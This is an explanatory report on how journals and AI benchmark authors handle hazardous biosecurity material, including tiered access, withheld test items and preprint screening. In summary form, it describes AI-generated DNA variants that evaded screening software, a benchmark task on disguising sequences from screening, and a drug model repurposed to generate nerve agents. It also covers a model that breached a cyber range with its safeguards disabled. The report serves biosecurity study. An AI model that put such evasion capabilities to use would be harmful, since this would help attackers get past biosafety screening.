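The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts before it published anything. Some wanted full disclosure so that others could repeat the work and build better defences, while others thought the possible consequences were too serious to share anything. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, one of the paper's authors, said at the National Academies workshop that the most cautious people had an outsized influence on the 2024 report, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

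According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz said on the podcast that the peer reviewers wanted some of the sensitive details the authors had left out. The authors then proposed sharing those details through a permanent system of tiered access, and *Science* agreed. Tessa Alexanian, another author, said the final paper contains a lot of information missing from the preprint.

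It is not publicly clear whether *Science*'s reviewers finally received the restricted files in confidence or accepted a promise that qualified researchers could get them after publication. If they received the files, they could have checked the reported detection rates against the sequences. Otherwise, they would have had to rely on the written methods and summary results.

The authors divided the restricted material into three tiers. For each one, they asked how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm, compared with what that person could already do alone:

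- **The paraphrased sequences.** These would save a person the trouble of setting up the AI tools.
- **The sequences with their screening results.** These would also show which designs the software had missed.
- **The code.** This would give a person the whole process for generating new variants.

The comparison also gave the authors a reason to publish more, because they gained little by hiding what a capable adversary could easily work out. Beal made a similar argument in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. He said there was no point in withholding information from people who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, because they were already "in the room".

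### How does IBBIS decide who gets access?

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, controls the files. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an article by Horvitz, describes how researchers request access. They tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to the material they will receive and includes a promise not to disclose it.

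Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said the procedure draws on how DNA companies screen their customers. IBBIS looks mainly for reasons to exclude someone and expects most applicants to succeed. Applicants need a purpose for using the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. If IBBIS turns people down, it lists its reasons and invites them to reply.

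The scheme also provides for reviewing requests after the authors have moved on, which would be a problem for the virology team. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. The rules also allow material to be released once it is no longer dangerous. Few university research groups could afford an endowment, though several might share the cost of a common scheme. Alexanian said that IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with others who had hazardous data.

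IBBIS is more independent than authors who decide requests themselves, but it is not fully separate from this study. Its technical lead is one of the authors, and its endowment came from the company that led the research. A scientist who suspected an error would therefore have to apply to an organisation with some interest in the paper's reputation. IBBIS could reduce this problem by excluding the authors from decisions on their critics' requests. Depending on its terms, the non-disclosure agreement might also make it hard for a critic to publish evidence of an error.

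Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised a broader objection to tiered access at the National Academies workshop, saying that once anyone has a file, it is out of the owner's control. An agreement can discourage a researcher from passing the sequences on, but IBBIS cannot retrieve them afterwards. Brase also pointed out that some products, such as biological design systems, are hard to share in stages because people either have access or they don't. The material from the *Science* paper was easier to share this way because the sequences could be separated from the code.

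Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Medical repositories already controlled access, but they did so to protect patients. Horvitz credited three editors with accepting the arrangement, including Valda Vinson. Six months before the paper appeared, Vinson had told the National Academies workshop that journals had no good general solution.

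### Has anyone outside the team checked the result?

No outside group appears to have published a study using the restricted files. The paper is only 14 months old, so IBBIS may have approved researchers who have not yet finished their work.

The original team reused the files in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether a customer could avoid detection by ordering a dangerous gene in pieces. The team cut 5,505 sequences from the first study into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four screening tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA). The other two performed less well but improved after an upgrade.

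This study does not independently confirm the first one, because its 13 authors include all 12 from the *Science* paper. They also chose AI-designed sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged, so they did not re-examine the variants that were hardest to catch. The follow-up is still a useful precedent for publishing because a different journal, *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology*, accepted the same arrangement, in which readers must apply to IBBIS for the supplementary data.

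Wittmann also took part in a laboratory study that avoided the treaty problem by using harmless proteins. Its results suggested that the AI tools might not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the updated software. That is reassuring about the 3% of variants that got through, but the study didn't check how the team counted them.

An outside group could test the main finding without requesting anything from IBBIS. It could create its own variants with the same open-source AI tools, although it would need the screening companies to cooperate. If the companies' original software missed most of the new variants and the updated software caught them, the result would support the paper's conclusion, but it would not confirm the exact percentages, which depend on the sequences used in the paper.

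### Three earlier disputes

In 2011, editors at *Science* and *Nature* had to decide whether to publish two papers on modified H5N1 bird flu in full. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had changed the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human influenza. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, initially recommended publishing the papers without some of the details. A World Health Organization panel supported full publication because of the work's value to public health.

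Under the board's recommendation, scientists with a good reason to see the missing details would have needed a way to get them, and no workable system existed. The board withdrew its objection in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, and the journals published both papers later that year. Michael Imperiale, an early member of the board, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the authors and the US National Institutes of Health had not followed the original advice. A body like IBBIS would have given the editors a middle option between publishing in full and permanently leaving out part of the methods.

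In a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a company that used AI to design drugs described an experiment with their software. It normally avoided toxic molecules, but they changed it to look for them. According to Michigan Public, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria in less than six hours. These included the nerve agent VX and unknown molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

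Urbina and colleagues did not publish the new structures or make any of the molecules, so readers could not check whether the predictions were plausible. The commentary was mainly meant to warn other scientists how easily someone could misuse such software, and a list of the most toxic molecules would have added little to that warning. They would have needed stronger evidence to claim that their software designed better poisons than a chemist could.

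*Nature* faced a more commercial dispute in May 2024, when it published a paper on AlphaFold 3. This Google DeepMind AI model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The paper included pseudocode, a written outline of the program, instead of the code. Other scientists could use the model only through a website that limited the number of predictions and the choice of molecules.

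More than 1,000 people signed an open letter objecting that scientists could not properly test the model or build on it. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had asked for the code and not received it. *Nature* defended its decision in an editorial, arguing that private companies fund most research and development and that journals should encourage them to submit work for peer review. In November 2024, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and allowed academic researchers to apply for the trained model.

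### Security reasons and commercial reasons

DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts about AlphaFold 3, but it also had a commercial interest in restricting access. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to develop drugs, and a DeepMind executive said at the time that the restrictions were partly meant to preserve Isomorphic's ability to do so.

When authors give both safety and commercial reasons for restricting access, an editor can look at whom the restrictions exclude. IBBIS tries to exclude people who might do harm, whether or not they compete with Microsoft. DeepMind's later release terms admitted academics but excluded commercial users, however trustworthy they were. That makes sense for protecting a drug business, but would make little sense if the main fear was that a lone scientist might design a weapon.

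The timing of a release can also help distinguish commercial restrictions from security ones. DeepMind published the code six months after the paper, and a company may need a head start of about that length. A security restriction should last as long as the danger does, which may be indefinitely. If a supposedly hazardous paper comes with a promise to release everything on a fixed date, an editor could fairly ask why the release would be safer by then.

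### What do journals' own policies require?

*Science* expects authors to share the data and code that readers need to assess a paper's conclusions, and its editors consider exceptions individually. They refer papers that raise dual-use concerns to the editor-in-chief and can consult outside experts. *Science* has approved the tiered arrangement with IBBIS once, as an exception. Other authors can cite it as a precedent, but they cannot assume that the editors will agree.

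Many *Science* papers without any security problem also fall short of full sharing. *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, from the publishers' association STM, reports an analysis of 2,680 articles that *Science* published between 2021 and 2024. Every article had a data availability statement, but only 69% shared data online or in the supplementary materials, so the presence of a statement does not show whether readers can get the data. Good reasons, such as patients' privacy, may explain the other 31%.

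Nature Portfolio, which publishes *Nature* and its sister journals, requires authors to share data, code and protocols as a condition of publication. Authors must tell the editors about any restrictions when they submit. If new code is central to the conclusions, editors and reviewers can ask to see it. *Nature* may still publish a paper when a reviewer asks for the code and doesn't receive it, as it did with AlphaFold 3.

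Its editors make the final decision, but they can also seek advice on whether publication would threaten security, usually while other experts are reviewing the science. The virology team could therefore expect an early discussion of its questions, though the policy does not guarantee that a virologist with security experience will take part.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many journals on bacteria and viruses, created a standing Responsible Publications Committee for these cases after the H5N1 dispute. If a paper appears to involve dual-use research of concern, a diverse group of experts gives it extra reviews and discusses it in depth. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop in April 2025 that ASM had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity, although it had asked some authors to make changes.

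This record has several possible explanations. Most microbiology papers are not especially dangerous, and small changes may fix the rest. The committee may also be reluctant to reject completed work. Imperiale did not say how many papers the committee had considered or what their authors had changed, so the record doesn't show how strict the committee is.

He did say that publication was "way too late" to stop dangerous research, and that most people who review such papers do not know what the concerns are. Authors can also shop around among journals, as they can among security conferences. Vinson agreed that risk assessment should begin before authors submit a paper. Journals could still help a little by asking authors at submission who had already assessed the risk. If nobody had, the editor could look for an expert early.

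Data repositories can also catch problems that journals miss, though a general curator might not recognise a hazardous virology question. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, told the workshop that its staff check every submission for sensitive material. If they decide not to publish a dataset, they direct its authors to repositories with more controlled access.

### What happened to the US dual-use policy?

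Journals have often borrowed their definitions of dangerous research from governments. The US policy of May 2024 covered dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It defined the latter as those that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among humans and cause at least moderate disease.

Executive Order 14292 rescinded this policy on May 5, 2025, according to the National Academies. The order gave the President's science and security advisers 120 days, until early September 2025, to review and replace it. Researchers continued to use the old categories, and a study of preprints from May 2026 relied on them to decide which papers were concerning.

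The end of the policy removed a shared definition of "dual-use research of concern", though it did not remove a direct legal duty from journals, because the government had aimed its rules at research institutions. If an editor asks whether a study fits the term, authors may now be unsure which definition applies. Editors could avoid the confusion by printing their own definition in the submission form.

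The policy would have been of limited help with AI papers in any case. US oversight concentrated on laboratories that handle biological materials, while the *Science* team worked entirely on computers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that federal dual-use rules also applied only to institutions that took government research money. It adds that scientists had to judge what harm they could "reasonably anticipate", a standard that people could apply very differently.

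Diggans saw the same problem in the risk reviews of the *Science* team's earlier report, and he called for more formal norms on what counts as a serious information hazard. Another speaker at the workshop, Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale, said his company's outside experts had reached agreement fairly easily. The company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, which may explain the difference, though it was also asking about a different product. A journal could likewise ask security reviewers to name the specific detail that worries them and say what somebody could do with it.

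### How do preprints weaken journals' control?

A journal can negotiate over a dangerous detail only if the authors have not already published it. Many biologists now post a preprint before peer review. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that developers may release an AI model's code and data at any stage of this process. Some skip journals and preprint servers and post their work on their own websites.

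Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said at the workshop that bioRxiv and medRxiv, the preprint servers for biology and medicine, screen submissions for dangerous material and review the riskier ones further. But he said the servers need more resources and a better process for recognising worrying material.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much concerning material gets through. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025, then narrowed these to 2,361 by searching for terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens. They had GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. These covered the categories in the rescinded US policy and five that the researchers devised, such as details about producing a pathogen.

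The model scored each paper three times. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score reached 3 on any criterion, and 232 of the 1,000 papers (23%) did. If the same share of the remaining 1,361 papers also qualified, the total would be about 548, or roughly 1% of all the preprints. The 23% figure applies only to papers that had already matched a list of alarming words.

Even the lower estimate is uncertain, because the result depends heavily on which AI model does the scoring. GPT-4.1 gave the selected papers a mean score of 1.16 across all the criteria, while a second model gave them 0.19. GPT-4.1's own scores also varied between runs on many criteria. No criterion reached the level of agreement between runs that researchers usually require for reliable conclusions, and only about half reached the lower level for exploratory work. Some criteria are also labeled inconsistently, including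 one that appears as "altered host range" in the text and "enhanced transmissibility" in a table.

A more basic limit is that Sharma and colleagues did not read the methods sections, supplementary files or code, where dangerous instructions are most likely to appear. An abstract might mention that a virus became better at evading immunity without explaining how. The search could also miss a hazardous paper that used unusual wording. No large group of human experts checked the scores, so it is unclear from the flags how many papers a biosecurity specialist would have wanted to restrict.

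The study does support a narrower point, that software can use few resources to pick out preprints that deserve a closer look, even if it cannot decide which ones are dangerous. When Sharma and colleagues tested 500 random bioRxiv papers that had not matched their search terms, the average score was only 0.02. A preprint server could use a similar filter to choose which papers its few expert reviewers check before they are posted.

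Sharma and colleagues also suggest that preprint servers let authors declare dual-use content with a checkbox, and that journals keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to verified researchers. Restricting access to the methods would work poorly if they were already in a preprint.

Authors can still use preprints responsibly. The *Science* team withheld more from its preprint than from its final paper, and released additional information only after arranging a safe way to share the rest. The journal kept its control in that case because the team had been cautious from the beginning.

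### Would Biosecurity Data Levels change publication?

Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to decide who can access their data long before they write a paper. They propose sorting information about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous skills. Level 0 covers most biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 includes measurements of changes that make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

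Under the proposal, scientists would classify their data before collecting any, and an oversight committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal. At the two highest levels, approved users would work inside a secure computer system and could export only results that passed a safety check. The rules would cover only new data, and governments would lift them for pathogens causing a serious current outbreak.

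Bloomfield and colleagues do not set any duties for journals, but under their plan an editor would probably receive a paper with an official data level and would not have to judge the hazard alone. Authors with restricted data could cite the level as their reason for not posting the files, and the editor could verify the level. Journals that normally require public data would probably need a standard exception for these cases.

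Peer review could become slower because reviewers might need approval to enter the secure system before examining Level 3 or 4 data. Anonymous reviewers would have to identify themselves to the system's operators, though the journal could arrange this without telling the authors who the reviewers were. The journal would also have to decide whether to publish a paper if none of its reviewers qualified for access.

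The plan might also discourage authors from using secrecy for commercial reasons. A company could not easily call its files a biosecurity risk if an independent committee had placed them at Level 0. The company could still refuse to share them, but it would have to give the editor its real reason.

The virology team would benefit less, because the proposed levels apply to data such as genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. Exam-style questions with expert answers do not clearly fit any of them. An answer key could help a criminal more than a large file of sequences, yet fall into the unrestricted level. Its authors and editor would still have to decide for themselves who could read it.

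## What happened to papers that withheld hazardous test material?

Less is publicly known about how AI benchmarks were reviewed than about the review of the *Science* study of DNA screening. The clearest case at a machine learning conference is ABC-Bench, a biology benchmark that ICML accepted in 2026 even though the published paper leaves out one of its three task prompts. Most comparable benchmarks appear in preprints or company reports, and it is often unclear whether any conference or journal has reviewed them.

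### ABC-Bench and the missing prompt

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents, models that can use software tools, could do three molecular biology tasks: design DNA fragments that a scientist could join together, write a program for a laboratory robot, and disguise a DNA sequence so that screening software would not recognise it. Most of the authors work at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent pandemics.

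The team printed the prompts for the first two tasks but withheld the prompt for the third, a screening task, for safety reasons, calling the risk an attention hazard. The paper gives no way to request the missing prompt and does not record whether ICML's reviewers saw it. ICML publishes the supplementary files of accepted papers by default, so the team probably did not upload the prompt there. Unless the team made a private arrangement with ICML, the reviewers probably judged the screening task from a description.

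The two printed prompts show that the human experts and the AI models worked from different versions. In the fragment task, the experts received numerical requirements and suggestions for useful software functions, which the models did not. In the robot task, the models received a copy of an instruction manual that the experts had to find online. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues explain that extra hints had helped earlier models but that newer ones did better with simpler prompts. Readers can compare the versions for these two tasks and decide whether the contest was fair, but they have to trust the team on the screening task because its prompt is not printed.

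A reviewer could have noticed one weakness in the evidence without seeing the withheld prompt. According to the abstract, all the tested agents outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. But on the screening task, three of the eight models refused every attempt and a fourth refused about 90% of them, and the results table gives no score for any of the four. The other four averaged between 39% and 78%, compared with 22% for the experts. The claim about all eight models is therefore unsupported on this task.

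The team's explanation of the hazard is also inconsistent. The team reassures readers in the impact statement that the tasks cover capabilities already documented in public literature, but in the results it attributes the models' lower scores on the screening task to the lack of any published protocol. If the second statement is right, the team had a better reason to omit the prompt than the impact statement suggests.

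Another laboratory could reuse the two printed prompts, but it would need the DNA sequences and the scoring program to reproduce the exact results. Partial release is most limiting when the main conclusion depends on the withheld material. Screening is the only task that outsiders cannot inspect, and it is also the subject of the strictest recommendation from Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues. They suggest that developers restrict this capability for everyone but offer tiered access to the other two.

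### Harmless questions as a substitute

An older approach is to write questions about harmless knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. The best-known example is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which ICML accepted that year. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues objected that existing evaluations were private, which made it hard for other researchers to work on reducing misuse. They removed sensitive and export-controlled information and published the remaining questions.

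One resource related to WMDP is available only on request. WMDP also serves to test "unlearning" methods, which try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model and need examples of the text to be forgotten. To get the biology examples, researchers fill in a form, CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*. They list their affiliations and every collaborator who may have access, and agree not to share the files without permission. The form includes an instruction to send an email if nothing arrives within 24 hours. Access that quick might well satisfy the NeurIPS condition on speed.

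Publishing the questions made WMDP easy to reuse. At least two of the six oral presentations listed in *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) relied on it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that it was also one of the three publicly described benchmarks that AI companies used most often to assess biological risk.

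The drawback is that WMDP scores are weaker evidence of danger. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), one of those two presentations, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions to check whether filtering a model's training data had removed hazardous knowledge. They caution that the questions do not directly measure dangerous capabilities, which may also require interpreting images or using tools. Ho and Berg thought that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. In their view, a low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous.

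Ho and Berg had similar doubts about LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of general biology research skills that companies also use in risk assessments. In one part, models look for errors inserted into public laboratory protocols for the benchmark. Real mistakes may look different, and a person planning harm could read the correct protocol instead. LAB-Bench was not designed to measure dangerous skills, so the criticism applies mostly to how companies use it.

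If the virology team replaced its 300 questions with harmless ones, reviewers could check every answer, but the team could claim only that the model outperforms specialists on harmless problems. To claim anything about dangerous problems, it would have to show that models that do well on harmless questions also do well on dangerous ones, which would require a set of dangerous questions.

### Removing the worst questions and sharing the rest

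SecureBio chose a different compromise for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks models to troubleshoot practical laboratory problems. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each one without knowing who had written it, and the team dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322. SecureBio calls this process "double-blind peer review", but the reviewers checked individual questions, whereas a conference reviewer would judge the whole study.

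Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. The best model in early 2025 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio has since reported a higher score for a model that had not yet been released.

To limit the hazard, SecureBio left out of the test a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous, and it did not put the finished dataset on the open web. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biological safety can get the dataset. In a project note about an evaluation of this kind, SecureBio is more cautious, ruling out open access and reserving the right to publish nothing, publish part of the test, or grant access case by case.

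Removing the most hazardous questions can raise or lower a model's score. Suppose the virology team drops its 60 most dangerous questions, of which the model answered only 15 correctly. Its score rises from 55% (165 of 300) to 62.5% (150 of 240), even though it did badly on the questions that mattered most. If the model had answered 45 of the 60 correctly, its score would fall to 50% (120 of 240), and readers would underestimate the danger. The team could correct for this by reporting the score on the deleted questions, but SecureBio couldn't do so for material it never turned into questions.

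Sharing the questions with selected groups keeps them intact and allows some independent checking. It also makes results easier to compare, because one organisation can give the same private test to many models. SecureBio's public dashboard, for example, covers models from nine companies over more than three years, with scores from VCT, ABC-Bench and other tests.

But the people with access don't represent the full range of potential critics. Many work for companies whose models the test evaluates, and those companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, supported VCT through its AI Safety Fund. A conference reviewer with no background in biological safety might not qualify for access. This matters because SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models' answers consistently differed from the experts' answer key, and only someone with the questions can investigate which answers were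 right.

*BioDisclose* plans more explicit requirements for applicants, who must describe their research purpose and how they will handle the data, and agree not to redistribute the material or use it to improve a model's capabilities. They may receive only the smallest subset their project needs. This reduces the damage from any single leak, but it could hinder a critic who suspects that the grading is biased across the whole benchmark and needs all the responses to show it.

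### Publishing the method and the results, but not the test

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) consists of prompts about every stage of a biological attack. Its creators published a detailed account of how they built and tried out the benchmark, but in the paper on the trial they withheld the name of the model.

Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web research, exercises in which people played attackers, and existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates and prompts that would not show whether a model offered more help than an ordinary web search, which left 1,010.

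None of the prompts has an official answer. In the trial reported in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 15 experts rated 942 of the model's responses for accuracy, completeness, danger to the public and two other qualities. The paper concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk. About 10% of the responses had combined scores for accuracy, completeness and danger that crossed the more cautious of two thresholds.

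Ackerman and colleagues point out that leaving out the answers reduces the hazard, and doing so let them include real dangerous pathogens in the prompts. They argue that harmless stand-ins may give misleading results because a model learns about each pathogen from different kinds of text. For example, a tightly controlled bacterium may have few public laboratory guides but a long written history as a weapon. This objection is plausible, but the paper does not compare the model's performance on dangerous pathogens and harmless stand-ins.

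Ackerman and colleagues overstate their case when they say that models cannot be trained on the benchmark because the correct answers aren't online. A developer with the prompts could pay experts to write answers and train a model on them. The prompts also carry some risk, since a thousand questions arranged by stage of attack could be an idea hazard.

The lack of an answer key also makes the results harder to reproduce. A computer can grade a multiple-choice test the same way every time, but each new B3 evaluation needs a panel of experts, and a different panel may give different ratings. Nobody else can repeat the published trial because Ackerman and colleagues did not name the model. It rarely refused dangerous prompts, and they were concerned that naming it could attract people who wanted answers to such prompts. They reasonably add that the trial was meant to demonstrate the method.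 The trial is good evidence that experts can use B3, but readers cannot use the finding that one anonymous model was fairly safe.

Before the papers appeared, the Frontier Model Forum, which also supported B3, said it was holding the dataset and the publications until an information hazard review was complete. It planned a similar review for a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would see the results first and decide whether and when to release them. Such a board is better qualified than most conference reviewers to decide what is dangerous. But its task is to prevent harm, so it might approve a paper that is safe to publish but contains a statistical error.

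### How much of this work goes through archival review?

Archival review means review for a permanent publication, such as a journal or conference proceedings. Two of the five benchmarks below have appeared in conference proceedings.

| Benchmark | Where it appeared | What the authors withheld | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | ICML 2024 | Sensitive information, removed before release; biology texts for unlearning | Applicants can request the texts |
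| VCT | Preprint, 2025 | The full question set, from open release | Safety teams, regulators and some academic researchers |
| B3 | Preprints, 2025 | The name of the tested model; the dataset, until a hazard review | The trial paper offers no way to learn the model's name |
| ABC-Bench | NeurIPS workshop 2025, then ICML 2026 | One of three task prompts | The paper gives no access route |
| BioDisclose | Preprint, 2026 | High-risk prompts and complete dangerous responses | Applicants, if approved |

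These five are prominent examples, not a representative sample, and nobody seems to have counted how many dangerous capability evaluations reach archival review. Two of the five did, WMDP and ABC-Bench. WMDP removed the hazardous content before releasing the benchmark, so reviewers could read the public questions. Only ABC-Bench reached conference proceedings with a hazardous part of the test missing from the paper.

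Authors may have little reason to wait for peer review, because AI companies don't wait for it before using a benchmark. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues cite reports from May to August 2025 in which four companies used tasks from ABC-Bench to assess their models, but the biosecurity workshop at NeurIPS did not accept the paper until September. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests without refusing harmless ones, appeared as a preprint in July. By November, the developer of an AI model called Beam had used it to assess the model, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

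*BioTIER* criticises policies that treat information as either public or private and recommends different levels of access for verified researchers. Its recommendations cover what an AI model should tell those researchers, not whether peer reviewers should be able to inspect a benchmark's hidden questions.

### What workshops and preprints offer

Workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a conference, review papers quickly. According to NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025), papers for the workshop were due on August 29 and authors received decisions on September 22, 24 days later. The 2026 dataset track took 20 weeks. A specialist workshop can probably more easily find reviewers who understand biology than a large conference, but 24 days leaves little time to arrange access to restricted files.

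*ABC-Bench* appeared at a workshop and then, in a fuller and considerably changed version, at ICML. In the abstract of the earlier version, the best model was Grok 3, which averaged 53% across the tasks. The ICML paper has results for eight other models. The team also changed the name of the model that programmed the laboratory robot from "GPT-4o-mini-high" to "o4-mini-high". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o4-mini are different models, so a reader of the earlier abstract could have tried to repeat the experiment with the wrong one. Reviewers may have prompted some of these changes, or the team may have been updating its work.

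Preprints are faster still, but nobody has to check them for errors. The paper on the B3 trial, for example, reports figures that cannot all be right. One of its measures counts a response as worrying if the experts rated it as dangerous, or as both accurate and complete. At the cautious threshold, the overall figure is 47.6%, but in a table that divides the same responses into nine categories, the figure is at least 75.9% in every category. An overall percentage cannot be lower than the percentage in every category.

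A reader can tell that the category figures are too high. Only 17.8% of responses passed the threshold for danger and 42.3% passed the one for completeness, so even if no response passed both, at most about 60% could count as worrying.

A second discrepancy is harder to resolve. Ackerman and colleagues report that 10.1% of responses exceeded the cautious threshold on their combined risk score, which would be about 95 of the 942, but elsewhere they put the number at 124, or about 13%. Determining which is right would require the experts' individual ratings. Neither problem overturns the conclusion that most responses were not very dangerous. A reviewer could have pointed out both problems without seeing any hazardous prompts, and the authors could then have corrected them.

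### Company reports

Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had disclosed by June 2025 in their model reports, also called system cards. They found nothing about biological risk evaluations from four of the companies. For the other four, they could interpret results on public benchmarks but had to take most of the unpublished tests on trust.

Some of the missing details were not hazardous. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set one danger threshold at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, and Ho and Berg could not determine whether scores could go that high. Stating the maximum score would not have helped anyone build a weapon. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives another example from the same report, a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers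 could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or detailed plans. One redacted sample question would have shown which, while keeping the other 32 private.

Model reports have become more candid in some respects. In November 2026, Beam's developer described a trial in which 20 people tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The developer acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant, covered one pathogen and included no laboratory work. A journal reviewer would probably have asked for more participants. But the developer used the trial as one of several inputs to its risk assessment of Beam, and having some evidence before a release, even if it is weak, may be more useful than waiting a year for stronger evidence.

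Outside evaluators also publish reports without peer review. SecureBio tested an unreleased model on four sets of private and semi-private questions, including VCT and HPCT. The report on that testing calls HPCT the Human Pathology Capabilities Test, but SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The slip is minor, but pathology and pathogens are different subjects, and readers may have little besides a private test's name to tell them what it measures.

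### The UK government's cyber-range report

Government institutes can act more independently than companies because they do not sell the models they test. A recent example is *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released on its own website on December 1, 2026, and credited to a team instead of named authors. AISI had tested three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The range's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted a way in.

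Constantin (2026) reported the next day, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, that the model had broken into the network in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could do. In a blog post about the tests, AISI also disclosed that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Outsiders would have struggled to discover that error themselves.

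To reproduce this result, a reviewer would need both the whole cyber range and a version of the model without its safeguards, which the public cannot use. AISI could share its network designs and logs, but OpenAI would have to provide the model. The same problem could affect any paper that measures what a model can do before its developer adds safeguards.

The main advantage of publishing directly was speed. By the following day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their defences. If AISI had first put the paper through a review process as long as the 2026 NeurIPS dataset track's, the warning would have come about 20 weeks later. AISI could still submit a version to a conference afterwards, as the ABC-Bench team did. Reviewers could then examine the methods without delaying the warning, though by then readers might care more about newer models.

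### Rejections that leave no trace

Public reviews give limited evidence of how reviewers treat withheld material, because at NeurIPS and ICML most of these reviews belong to accepted papers. If the organisers desk-reject a paper because its dataset is inaccessible, there are no reviews to publish. The list of papers from the 2025 biosecurity workshop is similarly limited, with 38 accepted papers and no rejected ones.

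Public reviews could be badly misleading if they cover only accepted papers. Suppose 20 teams submit papers that withhold all their test items from reviewers. The conference rejects 15 for that reason and accepts 5 whose other evidence is unusually strong. Anyone who reads the public reviews will see only the five accepted papers and may conclude that reviewers seldom mind withholding, even though three-quarters of the submissions were rejected for it.

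Authors' decisions add to the problem. Some teams that expect a rejection will never submit, and others will remove the hazardous questions before submitting, so their papers no longer look like cases of withholding. It is hard to tell from a preprint which of these happened. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues still cited VCT as a preprint in 2026, but the citation does not show whether a venue had rejected VCT, was still considering it, or had never received it.

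ICLR is the best place to look for objections because it releases rejected submissions along with their reviews. But a team with dangerous material has good reason to avoid a conference that will not delete its paper, so the cases there may be unusually mild. Conferences could provide better evidence without identifying anyone. NeurIPS already checks whether reviewers can open each new dataset, and it could report how many papers it rejected because reviewers could not open the data, and how many of those papers' authors had cited a risk of misuse.

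## Can reviewers judge a result without seeing the test items?

Reviewers can judge much of a benchmark paper from a good description, including how the authors wrote the questions, how they recruited human participants and whether the numbers support the conclusion. They cannot confirm that the answer key is right, which is a serious gap because experts who inspected a well-known public benchmark disputed a substantial share of its answers. Reviewers could learn a lot from even a small random sample of the questions, but only if they knew the subject well enough to recognise a mistake.

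### What a description can show

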